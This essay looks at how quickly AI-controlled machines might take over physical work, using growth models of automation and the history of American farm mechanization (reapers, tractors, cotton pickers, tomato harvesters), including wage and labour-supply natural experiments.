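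He also warns against taking comfort from the paradox, because robotics could have a breakthrough like the one in computer vision. Vision used to be a standard example of a task that was easy for people and hard for machines. Around 2012, neural networks running on graphics chips made machines much better at recognizing objects. The main ideas behind those networks dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out.

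Narayanan is right that the paradox is unproven as a rule about all tasks. But a growth forecast needs only a narrower rule about which of the jobs people do now will go to machines first. If nobody can reliably predict stock prices, for example, machines can't take that job over from people. The paradox could be a good guide to which existing jobs go first even if it fails for other tasks, but nobody seems to have tested this narrower version systematically either.

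The lack of a test affects the growth models. Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks machines take over are, on average, those where labor is expensive. They support this assumption with Moravec's paradox and a stylized diagram, and leave the measurement to future work. If the assumption is wrong, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people could be too high.

### The order in which machines took over farm work

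Farming offers a rough test because farm tasks differ widely in the sight and dexterity they need. In the United States, machines were doing much of the threshing, which separates grain from straw, by the 1850s. Horse-drawn reapers for cutting grain spread over the next two decades. Tractors replaced horses and mules for plowing in the first half of the twentieth century. Machines took over cotton picking mainly between the 1940s and the 1960s, and people still pick most strawberries by hand.

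This is mostly the order the paradox predicts. A threshing machine can stand in one place while people bring the crop to it, and it only has to beat and shake the grain loose. A reaper has to cross a field, but it cuts every stalk without choosing. Cotton bolls open over several weeks and at different heights, so a picker has to take the open ones and leave the rest. Strawberries are harder still, because the picker must find the ripe ones under the leaves and pick them without bruising them. The evolutionary explanation also fits, because primates have been picking fruit for tens of millions of years, while people have threshed grain for only about ten thousand.

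Plowing fits this pattern less well. It takes a lot of power and little judgment, yet farmers were reaping with machines long before engines took over plowing. Horses already plowed well, and early steam engines were too heavy and expensive for most fields. So the order in which tasks are mechanized also depends on what the new machine would replace.

Scale and crop value could explain much of the same pattern. American farmers grow wheat on tens of millions of acres and strawberries on well under 100,000, so a wheat machine has a much larger market. Wheat also survives rough handling, while a bruised strawberry loses most of its value. Even if the two crops had been equally easy to harvest by machine, the wheat harvest would probably have been mechanized first.

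Comparing tasks within one crop helps separate these explanations. The cotton gin, which pulls the fibers off the seeds, dates from 1793, about 150 years before machines picked much cotton. Cotton was the leading US export for much of the nineteenth century, so a small market can't explain the delay. The difficulty of picking and the South's cheap labor are better explanations.

With grapes, the obstacle to automation seems instead to be the damage that mistakes cause. Machines now harvest most of California's wine grapes, while people still pick table grapes by hand. Both kinds are about equally hard to find on the vine, but damage matters much less when the grapes will be crushed.

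Machines took over one part of milking long before the rest. In the first half of the twentieth century, vacuum machines replaced the farmer's grip, drawing milk by suction rather than by imitating a hand. A person still had to fit the cups to each cow, because that required sight. Robots that could find the udder and attach the cups reached farms only in the 1990s.

These cases are too few to prove a general rule, and anyone choosing examples can make the selection error that Narayanan describes. They do suggest that the need to see and select what to pick caused long delays, even in a large and valuable crop. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines still did less than half of all farm tasks in 1950, a century after threshing machines became common. But most of those machines had no sensors or computers, so we can infer little from the length of the delays about how long robots with AI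 would take.

### How long could people keep the physical work?

Some economists have tried to turn the difference between physical and cognitive work into a number of years. The starting point is a growth model by Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Restrepo defines as the ability to do every kind of work with enough computing power, or compute. People and computers can both do any task:

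amount of a task done = hours of human work + compute used ÷ compute needed to replace one hour

Restrepo includes physical work by counting the energy that machines use as part of compute. He assumes compute keeps growing without limit. Computers eventually do at least part of every bottleneck task, because the economy could not keep growing if it left such a task to a fixed number of people. From then on, output grows as fast as compute. People can still earn wages, but never more than the cost of the compute that would replace them, so labor's share of income falls toward zero. Some work that growth does not depend on, such as hospitality, may stay with people.

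In Restrepo's model, the compute needed to replace an hour of work can differ between tasks, but he does not estimate how much. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds the paradox by assuming that a physical task needs ten million times as much compute as a cognitive one. Computers can do all of a task once total compute reaches the number of hours worked times the compute needed per hour. If both tasks take the same number of hours, compute must grow ten-millionfold between the day it can cover the cognitive task and the day it can cover the physical one. With compute growing at a constant rate g:

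e^(g × delay) = gap, so delay = ln(gap) ÷ g

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and g is a logarithmic growth rate. Bara assumes that g is 0.2, meaning that compute grows about 22 percent a year, which gives a delay of 81 years. But Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6 in a year. At that rate the delay is about 17 years, and if compute quadrupled every year it would be about 12.

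| Physical work needs | Compute grows 22% a year | 2.6 times a year | 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as much compute | 23 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| 10,000 times | 46 years | 10 years | 7 years |
| 10 million times | 81 years | 17 years | 12 years |

Fourfold annual growth would be hard to keep up for twelve years. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and has reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion. Six more years at that pace would bring it to about $160 trillion a year, more than the world now produces. Cheaper chips and more efficient software could replace part of that growth in spending. If better software halved the compute needed for every task each year, the delay would be only 18 years, even with Bara's slow growth in compute.

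The size of the gap is little more than a guess. Bara calls his numbers rough, and ten million is the top of his range. He gives 10^11 to 10^13 operations a second for cognitive tasks and 10^15 to 10^18 for robots, so the gap could be as small as a factor of 100. He attributes the robot figures to Erdil's Epoch AI essay on Moravec's paradox, but the essay does not contain them. Erdil estimates that the entire human brain, which does both kinds of work, performs at most 10^16 operations a second.

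Bara's dates deserve even less weight than the delay between them. In his example, computers can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. But the example has only about 500,000 full-time workers. Bara also uses an estimate of the world's computing capacity per second as the capacity per year, so his figure is about 30 million times too small. Neither problem changes the delay, because the starting amount of compute and the number of workers cancel out.

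Even an 81-year delay in automating physical work would not keep growth slow in Bara's model. He gives cognitive and physical work equal weight and sets the elasticity of substitution between them at one. While people still do all the physical work, output therefore grows half as fast as compute, or about 10 percent a year. The delay protects wages, and labor keeps half of all income. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, argues that growth is very unlikely to speed up greatly without progress in handling the physical world. That would follow if the elasticity were well below one, as in Jones's two-task example, where an unlimited amount of the easy task only doubled output.

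If robots are short of data rather than compute, the formula needs different numbers. Goldberg's gap is 100,000 years of data against one. The largest robot dataset would close that gap in 17 years if it doubled every year, or in five if it grew tenfold every year. Robots might not need that much data, since children learn to handle objects within a few years. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI could discover a way to learn from far fewer examples. Its argument is that human learning evolved for hunting on the savanna but also works for string theory, so a method that AI developed in a data center would very likely work in the physical world too. But evolution produced physical skills before abstract thought, and AI would have to go in the opposite order, which weakens the analogy.

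## How long did it take to mechanize farming?

Guesses about how long people will keep doing the physical work range from a few years to eight decades, and most depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Farm history at least shows how long mechanization took in one industry. Four machines account for much of the mechanization of American fields: the reaper, the tractor, the cotton picker and the combine, which cuts and threshes grain in one pass.

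Obed Hussey patented a reaper in December 1833, and Cyrus McCormick patented a rival machine in 1834. Farmers mostly ignored both at first. *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (Rhodes, 2016) reports that the McCormick family sold two reapers in 1840, two in 1841, seven in 1842 and 29 in 1843. Farmers began to buy reapers in large numbers only in the mid-1850s, and by 1859 the McCormicks were selling more than 5,000 a year. *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870* (Olmstead, 1975) tries to explain the delay of about twenty years between the patents and widespread adoption.

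The combine took much longer to spread. Living History Farm's *Harvesting Wheat* dates the first successful one to 1836, when Hiram Moore patented a 17-foot-long machine that took 20 horses to pull. According to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, horse-drawn combines were available from the 1880s, but only some of the larger farms in the dry West used them. Farmers in the Midwest adopted the combine in the 1930s and 1940s, when they had tractors that could pull it.

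The figures for the other two machines, the tractor and the cotton picker, are better. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, compiled census counts of tractors and estimated how much of the country's farm horsepower they supplied. Heinicke and Grove (2008), in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*, tracked the share of each state's cotton crop that machines picked. The first patent for a cotton picker dates from September 1850, according to Gas Engine Magazine's *The History of Cotton Strippers*.

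| Machine | First patent or prototype | First commercial success | Half of adoption | Near-complete adoption (about 90%) | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper | 1833 | mid-1850s | probably 1860s | probably 1870s | Rhodes; Olmstead |
| Combine | 1836 | 1880s in the dry West, 1930s elsewhere | probably around 1940 | probably 1950s | Living History Farm; White |
| Tractor, by share of farm horsepower | 1870s (steam), by 1902 (gasoline) | 1917 | mid-1930s | early 1950s | White; Olmstead and Rhode |
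| Tractor, by share of farms that had one | as above | as above | about 1951 | still 81% in 1969 | Olmstead and Rhode |
| Cotton picker | 1850 | 1948 | about 1960 | 1967 | Gas Engine Magazine; Heinicke and Grove |

The dates marked "probably" are rough estimates from sales and regional reports, not national counts.

Inventing a machine that farmers wanted and getting it onto most farms took very different amounts of time. The cotton picker took almost a century to go from its first patent to factory production, but then only 19 years to harvest nine tenths of the crop. The gasoline tractor had its first commercial success within about 15 years, then took several decades to spread. A forecast for robots therefore depends heavily on whether they are now where the cotton picker was in 1930 or where it was in 1948.

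The answer also depends on what the forecaster counts. From the mid-1920s, except at the bottom of the Depression, horses and mules made up only 15 to 30 percent of the new power that farmers added each year. Most new investment was therefore already going to tractors, but tractors didn't supply half of all horsepower until the mid-1930s, and half of all farms didn't have one until around 1951. Horsepower is probably the best of the three measures for economic growth, because large farms tended to buy tractors first.

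### From steam engines on wheels to the general-purpose tractor

The first tractors were steam engines on wheels. They weighed more than 30,000 pounds without water, sank into wet ground and sometimes exploded. American makers built fewer than 2,000 a year in the 1890s. The first gasoline tractors, on sale from 1902, were nearly as heavy. They could pull a plow or harrow across open ground, or power a threshing machine by belt while parked, but they could not work in a field of growing crops.

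Plowing was still a good job to mechanize first. White cites an estimate that it took 60 percent of all the power needed to grow wheat, and many farmers kept one or two extra horses just for plowing. A tractor that could only plow was worth buying if it cost less than those horses. To replace the rest of the team, a tractor also had to do all the other work that horses did.

Henry Ford's Fordson, introduced in 1917, weighed a few thousand pounds and cost less than $1,000. In 1922 Ford cut its price from $625 to $395, and International Harvester, which grew out of McCormick's reaper business, was the only large competitor to match him. By 1923 the Fordson had 77 percent of the American market, according to *What steam power and generative AI have in common*. About two thirds of the country's tractor makers left the business between 1921 and 1924.

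The Fordson still could not be used for cultivating (weeding between the rows of a growing crop) because it sat too low and would have crushed the plants. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross 2017) quotes a 1922 study which found that tractors of this type could do 77 percent of the field operations in growing grain, but only 38 percent in row crops such as corn. A corn farmer with a tractor still needed four to six horses for the remaining work. Five or six horses could run the whole farm without a tractor, so the tractor replaced two horses at most.

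In the early 1920s, only about 6 percent of farms in the main corn states had a tractor. The saving from automating some tasks depends on whether the remaining tasks still require the same horse, worker or machine, so statistics on the share of tasks that AI can do can mislead.

International Harvester was working on a tractor for row crops by 1919. Its executives voted in 1921 to stop paying for the project, which continued only because the company's president provided a special fund. Olmstead and Rhode date the resulting tractor, the Farmall, to 1924, but the company built just 214 prototypes that year and began commercial production in 1925. The Farmall stood high enough to pass over young plants, and a farmer could adjust the distance between its wheels. Ford had no row-crop tractor project and stopped making tractors in 1928.

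Other improvements made the tractor useful for more jobs:

- The power take-off, which International Harvester offered from 1922, is a shaft that carries power from the engine to the implement behind the tractor. Earlier implements had drawn their power from a wheel rolling along the ground.
- Deere's power lift of 1927 raised the implement at the end of each row, which farmers had been doing by hand.
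- Rubber tires, available from 1932, let tractors haul loads and reach distant fields. They also made the engine's pull up to 50 percent more efficient in some jobs. Within six years, 95 percent of new tractors had them.
- The three-point hitch, which reached the market in the late 1930s, kept a plow level on uneven ground. Harry Ferguson had worked on it for almost twenty years.

White thinks the tractor's basic design was settled by about 1938, which was 36 years after the first gasoline tractors went on sale. International Harvester had introduced a smaller model in 1934 that suited farmers with a single horse or mule.

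The order in which farmers bought tractors supports the view that these improvements mattered. Gross compared 1,033 Midwestern counties. Between 1925 and 1930, the share of farms with a tractor rose by 0.4 percentage points more for each additional percentage point of a county's farmland in wheat, while the amount of corn made no difference. In the 1930s, after the Farmall and its imitators arrived, the pattern reversed and the corn counties caught up. The result holds when Gross accounts for farm size, debt, the number of horses and the distance to tractor dealers. He also finds that in 1940 the wheat counties tended to have tractors from before 1930, while the corn counties tended to have new ones. He estimates that if corn growers had adopted tractors as quickly as wheat growers, about 26 percent more Midwestern farms would have had a tractor in 1930.

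In 1940, four out of five American farmers with a tractor still kept horses or mules. That year, 53 percent of farms had horses or mules and no tractor, 19 percent had both, and under 5 percent had only a tractor. Some of this was affection or habit, but Olmstead and Rhode attribute most of it to jobs that tractors could not yet do. By 1954, farms with only tractors outnumbered farms with both by almost two to one.

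Hand labor lasted longest at harvest. Iowa had 128,516 tractors in 1940 but only 21,934 mechanical corn harvesters. In the South, the cotton harvest also slowed the adoption of tractors. A cotton grower who plowed and cultivated by machine and let his workers go in spring might not find enough people to pick the crop in the fall. Because no machine could pick cotton, people stayed employed at other tasks that machines could already do.

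### A century of failed cotton pickers

A cotton picker must find the open bolls, leave the plant healthy for later pickings, and avoid collecting leaves and stems, which stain the cotton and lower its price. In parts of Texas, where the plants were smaller, farmers could use a simpler machine that stripped everything off at once, but it did not work in the Mississippi Delta.

Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting* counts more than 1,800 cotton-harvesting patents in the century after 1850, with no success before 1942. Inventors tried suction, toothed strippers and electrically charged belts. Angus Campbell of Chicago built his first picker in 1889 and spent the next 20 years taking improved versions south to test them. Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton* describes a 1924 contest near Dallas between one experienced picker and an International Harvester machine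 with four suction hoses, each needing a man to hold it. After an hour, the hand picker was more than 50 yards ahead, and his cotton was cleaner.

Campbell's machines used spindles, thin rotating rods that wind the cotton fiber around themselves and pull it out of the boll. Barbed spindles gripped the cotton well but didn't release it, while smooth ones released it easily but had trouble gripping it. John Rust, who had picked cotton on his family's farm in Texas, found a solution in 1927. He remembered that cotton stuck to his fingers when it was wet with dew, so he licked a nail, twirled it in some cotton and found that the cotton stuck to it.

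Rust and his brother Mack, an engineer, built a machine with smooth, wet spindles. In 1931 it picked a bale of cotton in one day, and in 1933 an improved version picked five. Matthews estimates in *Rust and Boll* that a typical hand picker needed 15 days for a bale, so the first machine did the work of 15 people and the second the work of 75. Newspapers predicted mass unemployment, and the political boss of Memphis wanted Tennessee to ban the machine.

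But the Rusts did not yet have a machine they could sell. The spindles bent and collected gum, the tracks that drove them wore out, and the picked cotton still had leaves in it. The brothers planned to have six machines ready for the 1939 harvest but missed most of the season. A late test of one machine revealed serious faults, and they ran out of money before they could try again in 1940. John Rust later told *Fortune*, "I knew my machine wasn't commercially feasible."

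International Harvester had shelved its own spindle machine after the stock market crash of 1929. In 1940 its chief engineer, Clarence Hagen, redesigned the picker so that the tractor drove backward down the row and the spindles reached the plants before the tractor could knock the cotton to the ground. The company also got barbed spindles to release their cotton, which Rust had thought impossible. It announced in December 1942 that the picker was ready, but wartime steel shortages delayed mass production, and its Memphis factory didn't open until April 1948. That was 17 years after a machine first picked a bale in a day, though the Depression and the war account for some of the delay.

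After that, farmers switched quickly. Machines picked 10 percent of the national crop in 1951 and 90 percent about 16 years later. Invention & Technology's *"Old Red" Cotton Picker* gives 96 percent for 1969.

| Region | Year machines picked 10% of the crop | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| West | 1951 | 11 |
| Delta | 1953 | 14 |
| Southeast | 1960 | 9 |
| United States | 1951 | 16 |

Mechanization took longer nationally than in any single region because the regions started at different times. The Southeast started last and took the least time, perhaps because its growers could buy a machine that others had tested for a decade. For comparison, Heinicke and Grove cite a study of 265 innovations in which going from 10 to 90 percent took an average of 41 years.

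Mechanical cotton pickers spread faster than experts expected. In 1947 International Harvester estimated that it could sell 7,113 pickers in total, but by 1963 it had sold more than 24,000 in the United States. A government committee expected machines to pick 10 percent of the Arkansas crop in 1955, but they picked 25 percent. One reason was that each acre was producing much more cotton, which lowered the cost of picking a pound by machine. The forecasters had also watched inventors fail for decades, which may have led them to expect slow adoption too. Their mistake is a reason not to assume that a robot that takes a long time to invent will also take a long time to spread.

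### Which of these delays would AI-controlled machines share?

Cheap labor partly explains why farms were slow to mechanize, but there were other causes, some of which would matter much less for machines controlled by AI.

Probably the most important reason for the delay was that the early machines were unfinished. Olmstead described the reaper of the 1830s as a crude, heavy and unreliable prototype. Hussey's reaper, for example, clogged in damp grain. A worker also had to rake the cut grain into bundles until self-raking models arrived in the 1850s, as Minnesota Historical Society's *What Is That Machine?* explains. Olmstead was objecting to the economist Paul David, who argued in the 1960s that farmers didn't buy reapers before the mid-1850s because most American farms were too small to make one pay. David's analysis assumed that the reaper hardly improved between 1833 and the 1870s. McCormick's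 company had encouraged that mistake by advertising for decades that its founder's reaper had worked well from the start.

Olmstead and Rhode find something similar for tractors. In their statistical model, the growth of farms explains about 8 percent of the rise in tractor adoption between 1920 and 1960. Cheaper tractors and fuel, relative to wages, explain another 22 percent. Most of the rest is change over time that the model can't break down further. That change probably includes both better tractors and the spread of information about them, so it is only indirect evidence that design was the main obstacle.

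AI-controlled machines share this problem, because no robots can yet do most physical jobs reliably. But a company can test a warehouse robot every day of the year, whereas farm inventors could test a harvester only when the crop was ripe. International Harvester's engineers started in southern Texas in late July and followed the harvest north, but if they found a fault at the end of the season, they had to wait until the next summer to test a fix.

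A second cause of delay was that early tractors could do only some of a farm's tasks. Robots have the same limitation, but it may be easier to overcome. A farmer could not turn a Fordson into a Farmall, but a robot with good enough hands might learn a new task from a software update, so its owner would not have to replace it. If the hands are the problem, however, the owner would need new hardware, as the farmer did. Horses also made it unusually costly to mechanize only some tasks, because a farmer who needed a horse for a few weeks had to feed it all year. When a machine does only part of a worker's job, an employer can often still save money by cutting the worker's hours or giving the worker something else to do.

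Small farms and lack of credit are the causes of slow mechanization least likely to matter again. Large farms did adopt tractors sooner, but small farmers could hire someone who owned one. In the western United States and Canada, hired work made up 44 percent of plowing by gasoline tractors between 1905 and 1909. Farmers also rented or bought more land once they had a tractor, so farm size was partly a result of mechanization. During the Second World War, the manufacturer Massey-Harris organized crews to harvest other people's grain with its new self-propelled combines. Each machine cut an average of 2,038 acres in a year, according to Living History Farm's *Self-Propelled Combines*, far more than most farmers had.

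The evidence on credit is more disputed. The historian Sally Clarke calculated that only about half of the Corn Belt farms large enough to profit from a tractor had one in 1929. She blamed a lack of money and credited government lending in the 1930s with the later rise in tractor ownership. Gross doubts this, because about 80 percent of Midwestern farms had a car by 1930 and only 25 percent had a tractor. Farmers in the Dakotas were also among the first to buy tractors, although lenders were foreclosing on a large share of farms there. Ford and International Harvester both offered financing. Families may have had other reasons to buy a car first, but the comparison makes it hard to believe that credit was the main obstacle.

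A business that can't afford a robot could likewise rent one. Robots would be easier to share than farm machines were, because neighboring farms tend to need the same machine in the same week. The cotton picker was harder to share than the wheat combine because ripe cotton loses quality if it stays in the field too long.

Repairs and skills are a mixed case. Roy Bainer, an early tractor owner who became a leading agricultural engineer, recalled that before better air filters arrived, his tractors lost power and needed engine work within a year. Except for Ford, the companies that succeeded in tractors had started in farm equipment, not cars. Olmstead and Rhode think these companies had an advantage because of their dealers and close contact with farmers. Robots have many moving parts and will also need mechanics and spare parts, at least until robots can repair each other.

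The skill needed to operate the machine should be less of an obstacle. In 1950 the typical adult had 9 to 12 years of schooling in the western cotton states and about 8 in the southern ones, and Heinicke and Grove think this helped the West adopt the cotton picker first. They put at least as much weight on the West's flat, dry fields, where a picker could work four times as many hours in a season. Schooling was about equally low in the Delta and the Southeast, so it can't explain why the Delta was seven years ahead. Even if schooling did matter, a company can copy an AI system's skills to every robot it sells, whereas a farmer had to learn to drive each new machine.

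The last cause is the equipment that people already own. As tractors spread, horses became cheaper. After inflation, a mature horse was worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915, and the price of feed fell as well. In Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee, horse prices halved between 1920 and 1925, although only 1.3 percent of farms there had a tractor. Some tractor dealers in California took horses as trade-ins and shipped them to the South. Mechanization in one region thus lowered the price of horses in another and slowed the switch to tractors there.

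Horse breeders expected tractors to replace horses and cut back quickly. By 1931 they were raising only about half the colts needed to maintain the number of working animals. But the horses already alive kept working, and the average age of horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935. This is why most new investment went to tractors so long before they supplied most of the power.

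Existing trucks, forklifts and factory equipment could slow the adoption of AI-controlled machines in the same way. Their owners have already paid for them, and used ones would get cheaper as demand fell. A robot that could drive an existing forklift would avoid much of this delay, unlike one that needed a new kind of warehouse. An employer who replaces human workers loses no equipment, but wages could still fall, which would make machines less attractive to buy, much as cheap horses did.

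## Did wages and labor supply decide when farms mechanized?

A farmer can work out a machine's break-even wage, above which it is cheaper than the workers it replaces, from its yearly cost:

break-even wage = yearly cost of the machine ÷ hours of paid work it saves in a year

A machine's yearly cost includes wear, interest, fuel and repairs. A machine that covers more land in a year has a lower break-even wage, because it spreads part of this cost over more hours of labor saved.

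Paul David's argument that most farms were too small for a reaper before the mid-1850s rests on this kind of calculation. He assumed that a reaper lost a tenth of its price to wear each year and that interest cost another 3 percent, for a total of 13 percent. In 1849–53 a reaper cost as much as 97.6 days of a farm worker's pay, so owning one cost 12.7 days' pay a year. It saved 0.273 of a day's work on each acre. The smallest farm on which it was worth buying was therefore:

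12.7 days ÷ 0.273 days per acre = 46.5 acres of grain

The average Midwestern farm had only about 25 acres of grain. A reaper saved about seven days' work a year on a farm that size, and wages would have had to be 86 percent higher for it to pay for itself. By 1854–57, wages had risen by about a third relative to the price of a reaper, and the acreage at which one paid for itself had fallen to 35. The average farm now grew about 30 acres, so wages needed to be only 17 percent higher for a reaper to pay there, and it already paid on many larger farms.

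An older explanation, which the Richmond Fed also describes, is that the Crimean War cut off Russian grain exports and raised the price of wheat. The two explanations are compatible, because when wheat prices rise, farmers plant more wheat and compete for harvest workers, which raises wages.

Olmstead replied that farmers shared and hired reapers, so the size of any one farm mattered much less than David thought. Two neighbors with 25 acres each had enough land together to justify buying a reaper, even at the prices of 1849–53. In *Beyond the Threshold* (1995), Olmstead and Rhode studied records of early buyers and found that a surprising number had small farms. They also found that local markets for reaper services helped the machine spread quickly.

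This is a serious problem for David's explanation of the timing, because neighbors could have shared a reaper in 1845 as well. But the break-even rule still holds if it is applied to all the acres the machine cuts in a year, whoever owns the land. Sharing may even make wages more important. If every farmer can hire a reaper at the same price per acre, they all face roughly the same break-even wage, and a small rise in wages could lead many of them to switch to the reaper at once.

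### Did farmers buy tractors too slowly?

Economists call anything that stops people from buying a profitable machine, such as a lack of credit or information, a friction. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri asked whether frictions were needed to explain the tractor's slow spread. In their model, farmers can rent tractors, horses and land by the year and always choose the cheapest combination. Manuelli and Seshadri fed the model actual wages, prices and tractor quality for 1910 to 1960.

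The model reproduces the slow start of tractor adoption and its rapid growth after 1940. Farm wages, adjusted for inflation, hardly changed between 1910 and 1930, fell by half by 1934, and doubled in the 1940s. The price of an average tractor rose modestly between 1920 and 1955, while its quality more than doubled. Tractor work was a very good substitute for horse work, with an elasticity of substitution of about 5.5. Horses needed more labor than tractors, so higher wages made horses the more expensive choice.

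Manuelli and Seshadri also ran the model with one cause removed at a time. With wages held at their 1910 level, it predicts about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s, so most of the tractors would have come without any rise in wages. With tractor quality held at its 1910 level, it predicts far too few in every decade, especially after 1940. These results suggest that quality mattered at least as much as wages, though Manuelli and Seshadri put more emphasis on wages.

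They also find that the price of horses had little effect on tractor adoption, because buying a horse was a small part of the cost of using one. This conflicts with Olmstead and Rhode's view that cheap horses slowed adoption.

The model's good fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Manuelli and Seshadri chose its settings to match the number of tractors relative to farm output in 1910 and 1960, and they adjusted productivity every year to match actual output, so only the path between those years tests the model. A model without frictions can also fit the record even if some farmers lacked credit.

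Another problem is that the model takes wages as given. Farm workers may have left because factories paid better, which would have made tractors worth buying, or they may have left because tractors had replaced them. To separate these explanations, economists look for natural experiments, in this case events that removed workers for reasons unrelated to machines.

### Cotton, the flood and the border

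Southern cotton is the best-known case of cheap labor delaying machines. Tenant families did most of the work. Many were Black sharecroppers, who farmed a plot in return for part of the crop. White planters kept this labor cheap partly by force. Southern states had made it illegal to hire away another planter's workers or to be unemployed and homeless, and the threat of violence discouraged people from demanding more.

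How planters paid for labor also mattered. Using tractors for planting and cultivating cut the labor needed by about 30 percent, but planters still needed every family at harvest, so they usually took families on for the whole year. A tractor that saved a month of work in spring might not reduce what the planter paid for labor. Under the break-even rule, only the hours that the employer stops paying for count as savings, and many plantations had few such hours until a machine could pick the cotton.

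In 1927 the Mississippi River broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Local planters effectively ran many of the relief camps, where guards forced Black refugees to work and beat people who tried to leave. Many families went north as soon as they could. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) uses the flood as a natural experiment. It covers 163 cotton-growing counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee, and compares flooded counties with others in the same state that had been similar before the flood.

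By 1930, the Black share of the population had fallen by 14 percent in flooded counties relative to the others, and it did not recover in the following decades. By 1940, farm equipment in the flooded counties was worth 46 to 81 percent more than it would otherwise have been, depending on which differences between counties Hornbeck and Naidu control for. The number of tractors more than doubled relative to other counties, but the base was so low that this added only about four tractors per hundred farms. Planters bought more mules at first, and the number of mules in flooded counties fell behind only in the 1950s.

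There was no clear gap in machinery between flooded counties and others in 1930, but one grew over the following decades. If the gap had arisen because planters replaced the large amount of equipment lost in the flood with better machines, it should have been largest just after the flood and then closed as other counties replaced their machines too. Hornbeck and Naidu also found no similar rise in machinery in cotton counties near other Southern rivers, which had no such flood. The estimates for the 1950s and 1960s are less certain, because many other things were changing in the South by then.

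Planters tried to bring their workers back. The price of their land did not jump when the workers stayed away, though it should have if machines had been more profitable all along. Mechanizing was their best response to losing cheap labor, but keeping that labor would apparently have been more profitable.

After the Second World War, migration and mechanization reinforced each other. City jobs drew workers away, which gave planters a reason to buy mechanical cotton pickers, and the machines then displaced workers who had stayed. Historians disagree about which effect was larger, but Heinicke and Grove note that most of the South's rural workforce had gone by 1970. This feedback may help explain why mechanization was so fast once it began.

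A second natural experiment began when Congress limited immigration from Europe, first in 1921 and more strictly in 1924. Around 800,000 Europeans a year arrived in the early 1910s, but by 1929 the annual limit was 150,000. The quotas cut immigration most from Italy, Russia and other countries in southern and eastern Europe. *The Effect of Immigration Restrictions on Local Labor Markets* (Abramitzky, Ager and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares places where many immigrants came from those countries with places where they came from countries such as Germany or Ireland.

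Employers responded in three different ways:

- **Cities found other workers.** For every 1.5 immigrants they lost, about 2.6 people arrived from elsewhere in the United States or from Canada, Mexico and the Caribbean.
- **Farmers changed what they grew.** They moved from corn and hay toward wheat, which needed more machinery and less labor. For each percentage point of exposure to the quotas, spending on farm labor fell by about 3.5 percent.
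- **Mines shrank.** Miners still did most of the drilling and loading by hand, and good machines for those jobs came only in the 1940s. Mining lost workers, and equipment per worker fell as well.

The evidence on farms is indirect, because the census did not count tractors until 1925, and Abramitzky and colleagues find no change in the use of horses and mules. The evidence from mines is at least as relevant to AI. When miners became scarce and no machine could replace them, output fell. Despite the shortage, it took about twenty years for such a machine to appear.

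### Why wages did not rise after 1964

Between 1942 and 1964 the United States admitted Mexican farm workers, known as braceros, on contracts that typically lasted six weeks to six months. The program grew to supply almost half a million seasonal workers a year. In March 1962 President Kennedy's administration sharply raised the wage farmers had to pay braceros, and President Johnson's administration ended the program on December 31, 1964. Both administrations expected American farm workers to benefit.

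Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether wages and labor supply decided when farms mechanized. No one had compiled the number of braceros in every state, so they collected the figures from government archives. They then compared six states where braceros had been more than 20 percent of seasonal farm workers in 1955, including California and Texas, with states that had fewer or none.

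In a state where braceros made up 30 percent of the workers, losing them should have raised wages by about 12 percent if farmers kept growing the same crops in the same way, with the same equipment. If farmers could buy more of the equipment they already used, wages should have risen by about 3 percent. But wages in the most affected states rose no faster than in states with few braceros, and more slowly than in states with none. The data rule out even the 3 percent effect with reasonable confidence. The number of Americans in seasonal farm work did not rise.

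The braceros do not appear to have come back illegally. More than 99.5 percent of those who arrived in 1963 and 1964 registered as returning to Mexico, and border arrests did not rise substantially in the next few years. Clemens and colleagues think farmers changed their methods instead.

Labor can become scarce without becoming more expensive, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose picking an acre of tomatoes takes 40 hours by hand, or 20 hours with a machine that costs $30 per acre. The break-even wage is $30 ÷ 20 hours saved, or $1.50 an hour. There are 1,000 acres of tomatoes, and workers offer 30,000 hours.

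At $1.50, both methods cost the same. All 30,000 hours find work if farmers pick 500 acres by hand and 500 by machine. Now 5,000 hours disappear. If the wage rose above $1.50, every farmer would want a machine, and together they would need only 20,000 hours. Workers would be offering 25,000, so the wage would fall back. It settles at $1.50 again, with 250 acres picked by hand and 750 by machine:

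250 × 40 hours + 750 × 20 hours = 25,000 hours

In this example, the wage can rise only when fewer than 20,000 hours of labor are left, because by then every acre has a machine. Until then, scarcer labor leads farms to use more machines but doesn't raise the wage.

The example assumes that farmers can get more machines quickly at the same price, which was nearly true for California's tomato growers. Harvesters that roughly doubled output per worker had been available since the late 1950s, but in 1964 machines picked only about 4 percent of the state's processing tomatoes, the kind used for canning and ketchup. That share rose to about 25 percent in 1965, 66 percent in 1966 and 95 percent in 1968. Going from 10 to 90 percent took about three years, compared with 9 to 14 years for cotton picking, depending on the region.

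Clemens and colleagues find no such jump in Ohio, where the end of the program removed no workers. The comparison is imperfect because the machine may also have suited California's dry fields better. Votes in Congress suggest that growers did not let the program end because they no longer needed it, a possibility Clemens and colleagues also consider. Support fell sharply in 1963 only among representatives of states that did not rely on braceros.

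Most other crops had no such machine. Clemens and colleagues tracked six of them, and production of five fell a lot in the affected states and stayed down. Without a machine, a farmer can pay workers more only until it becomes more profitable to grow another crop or none.

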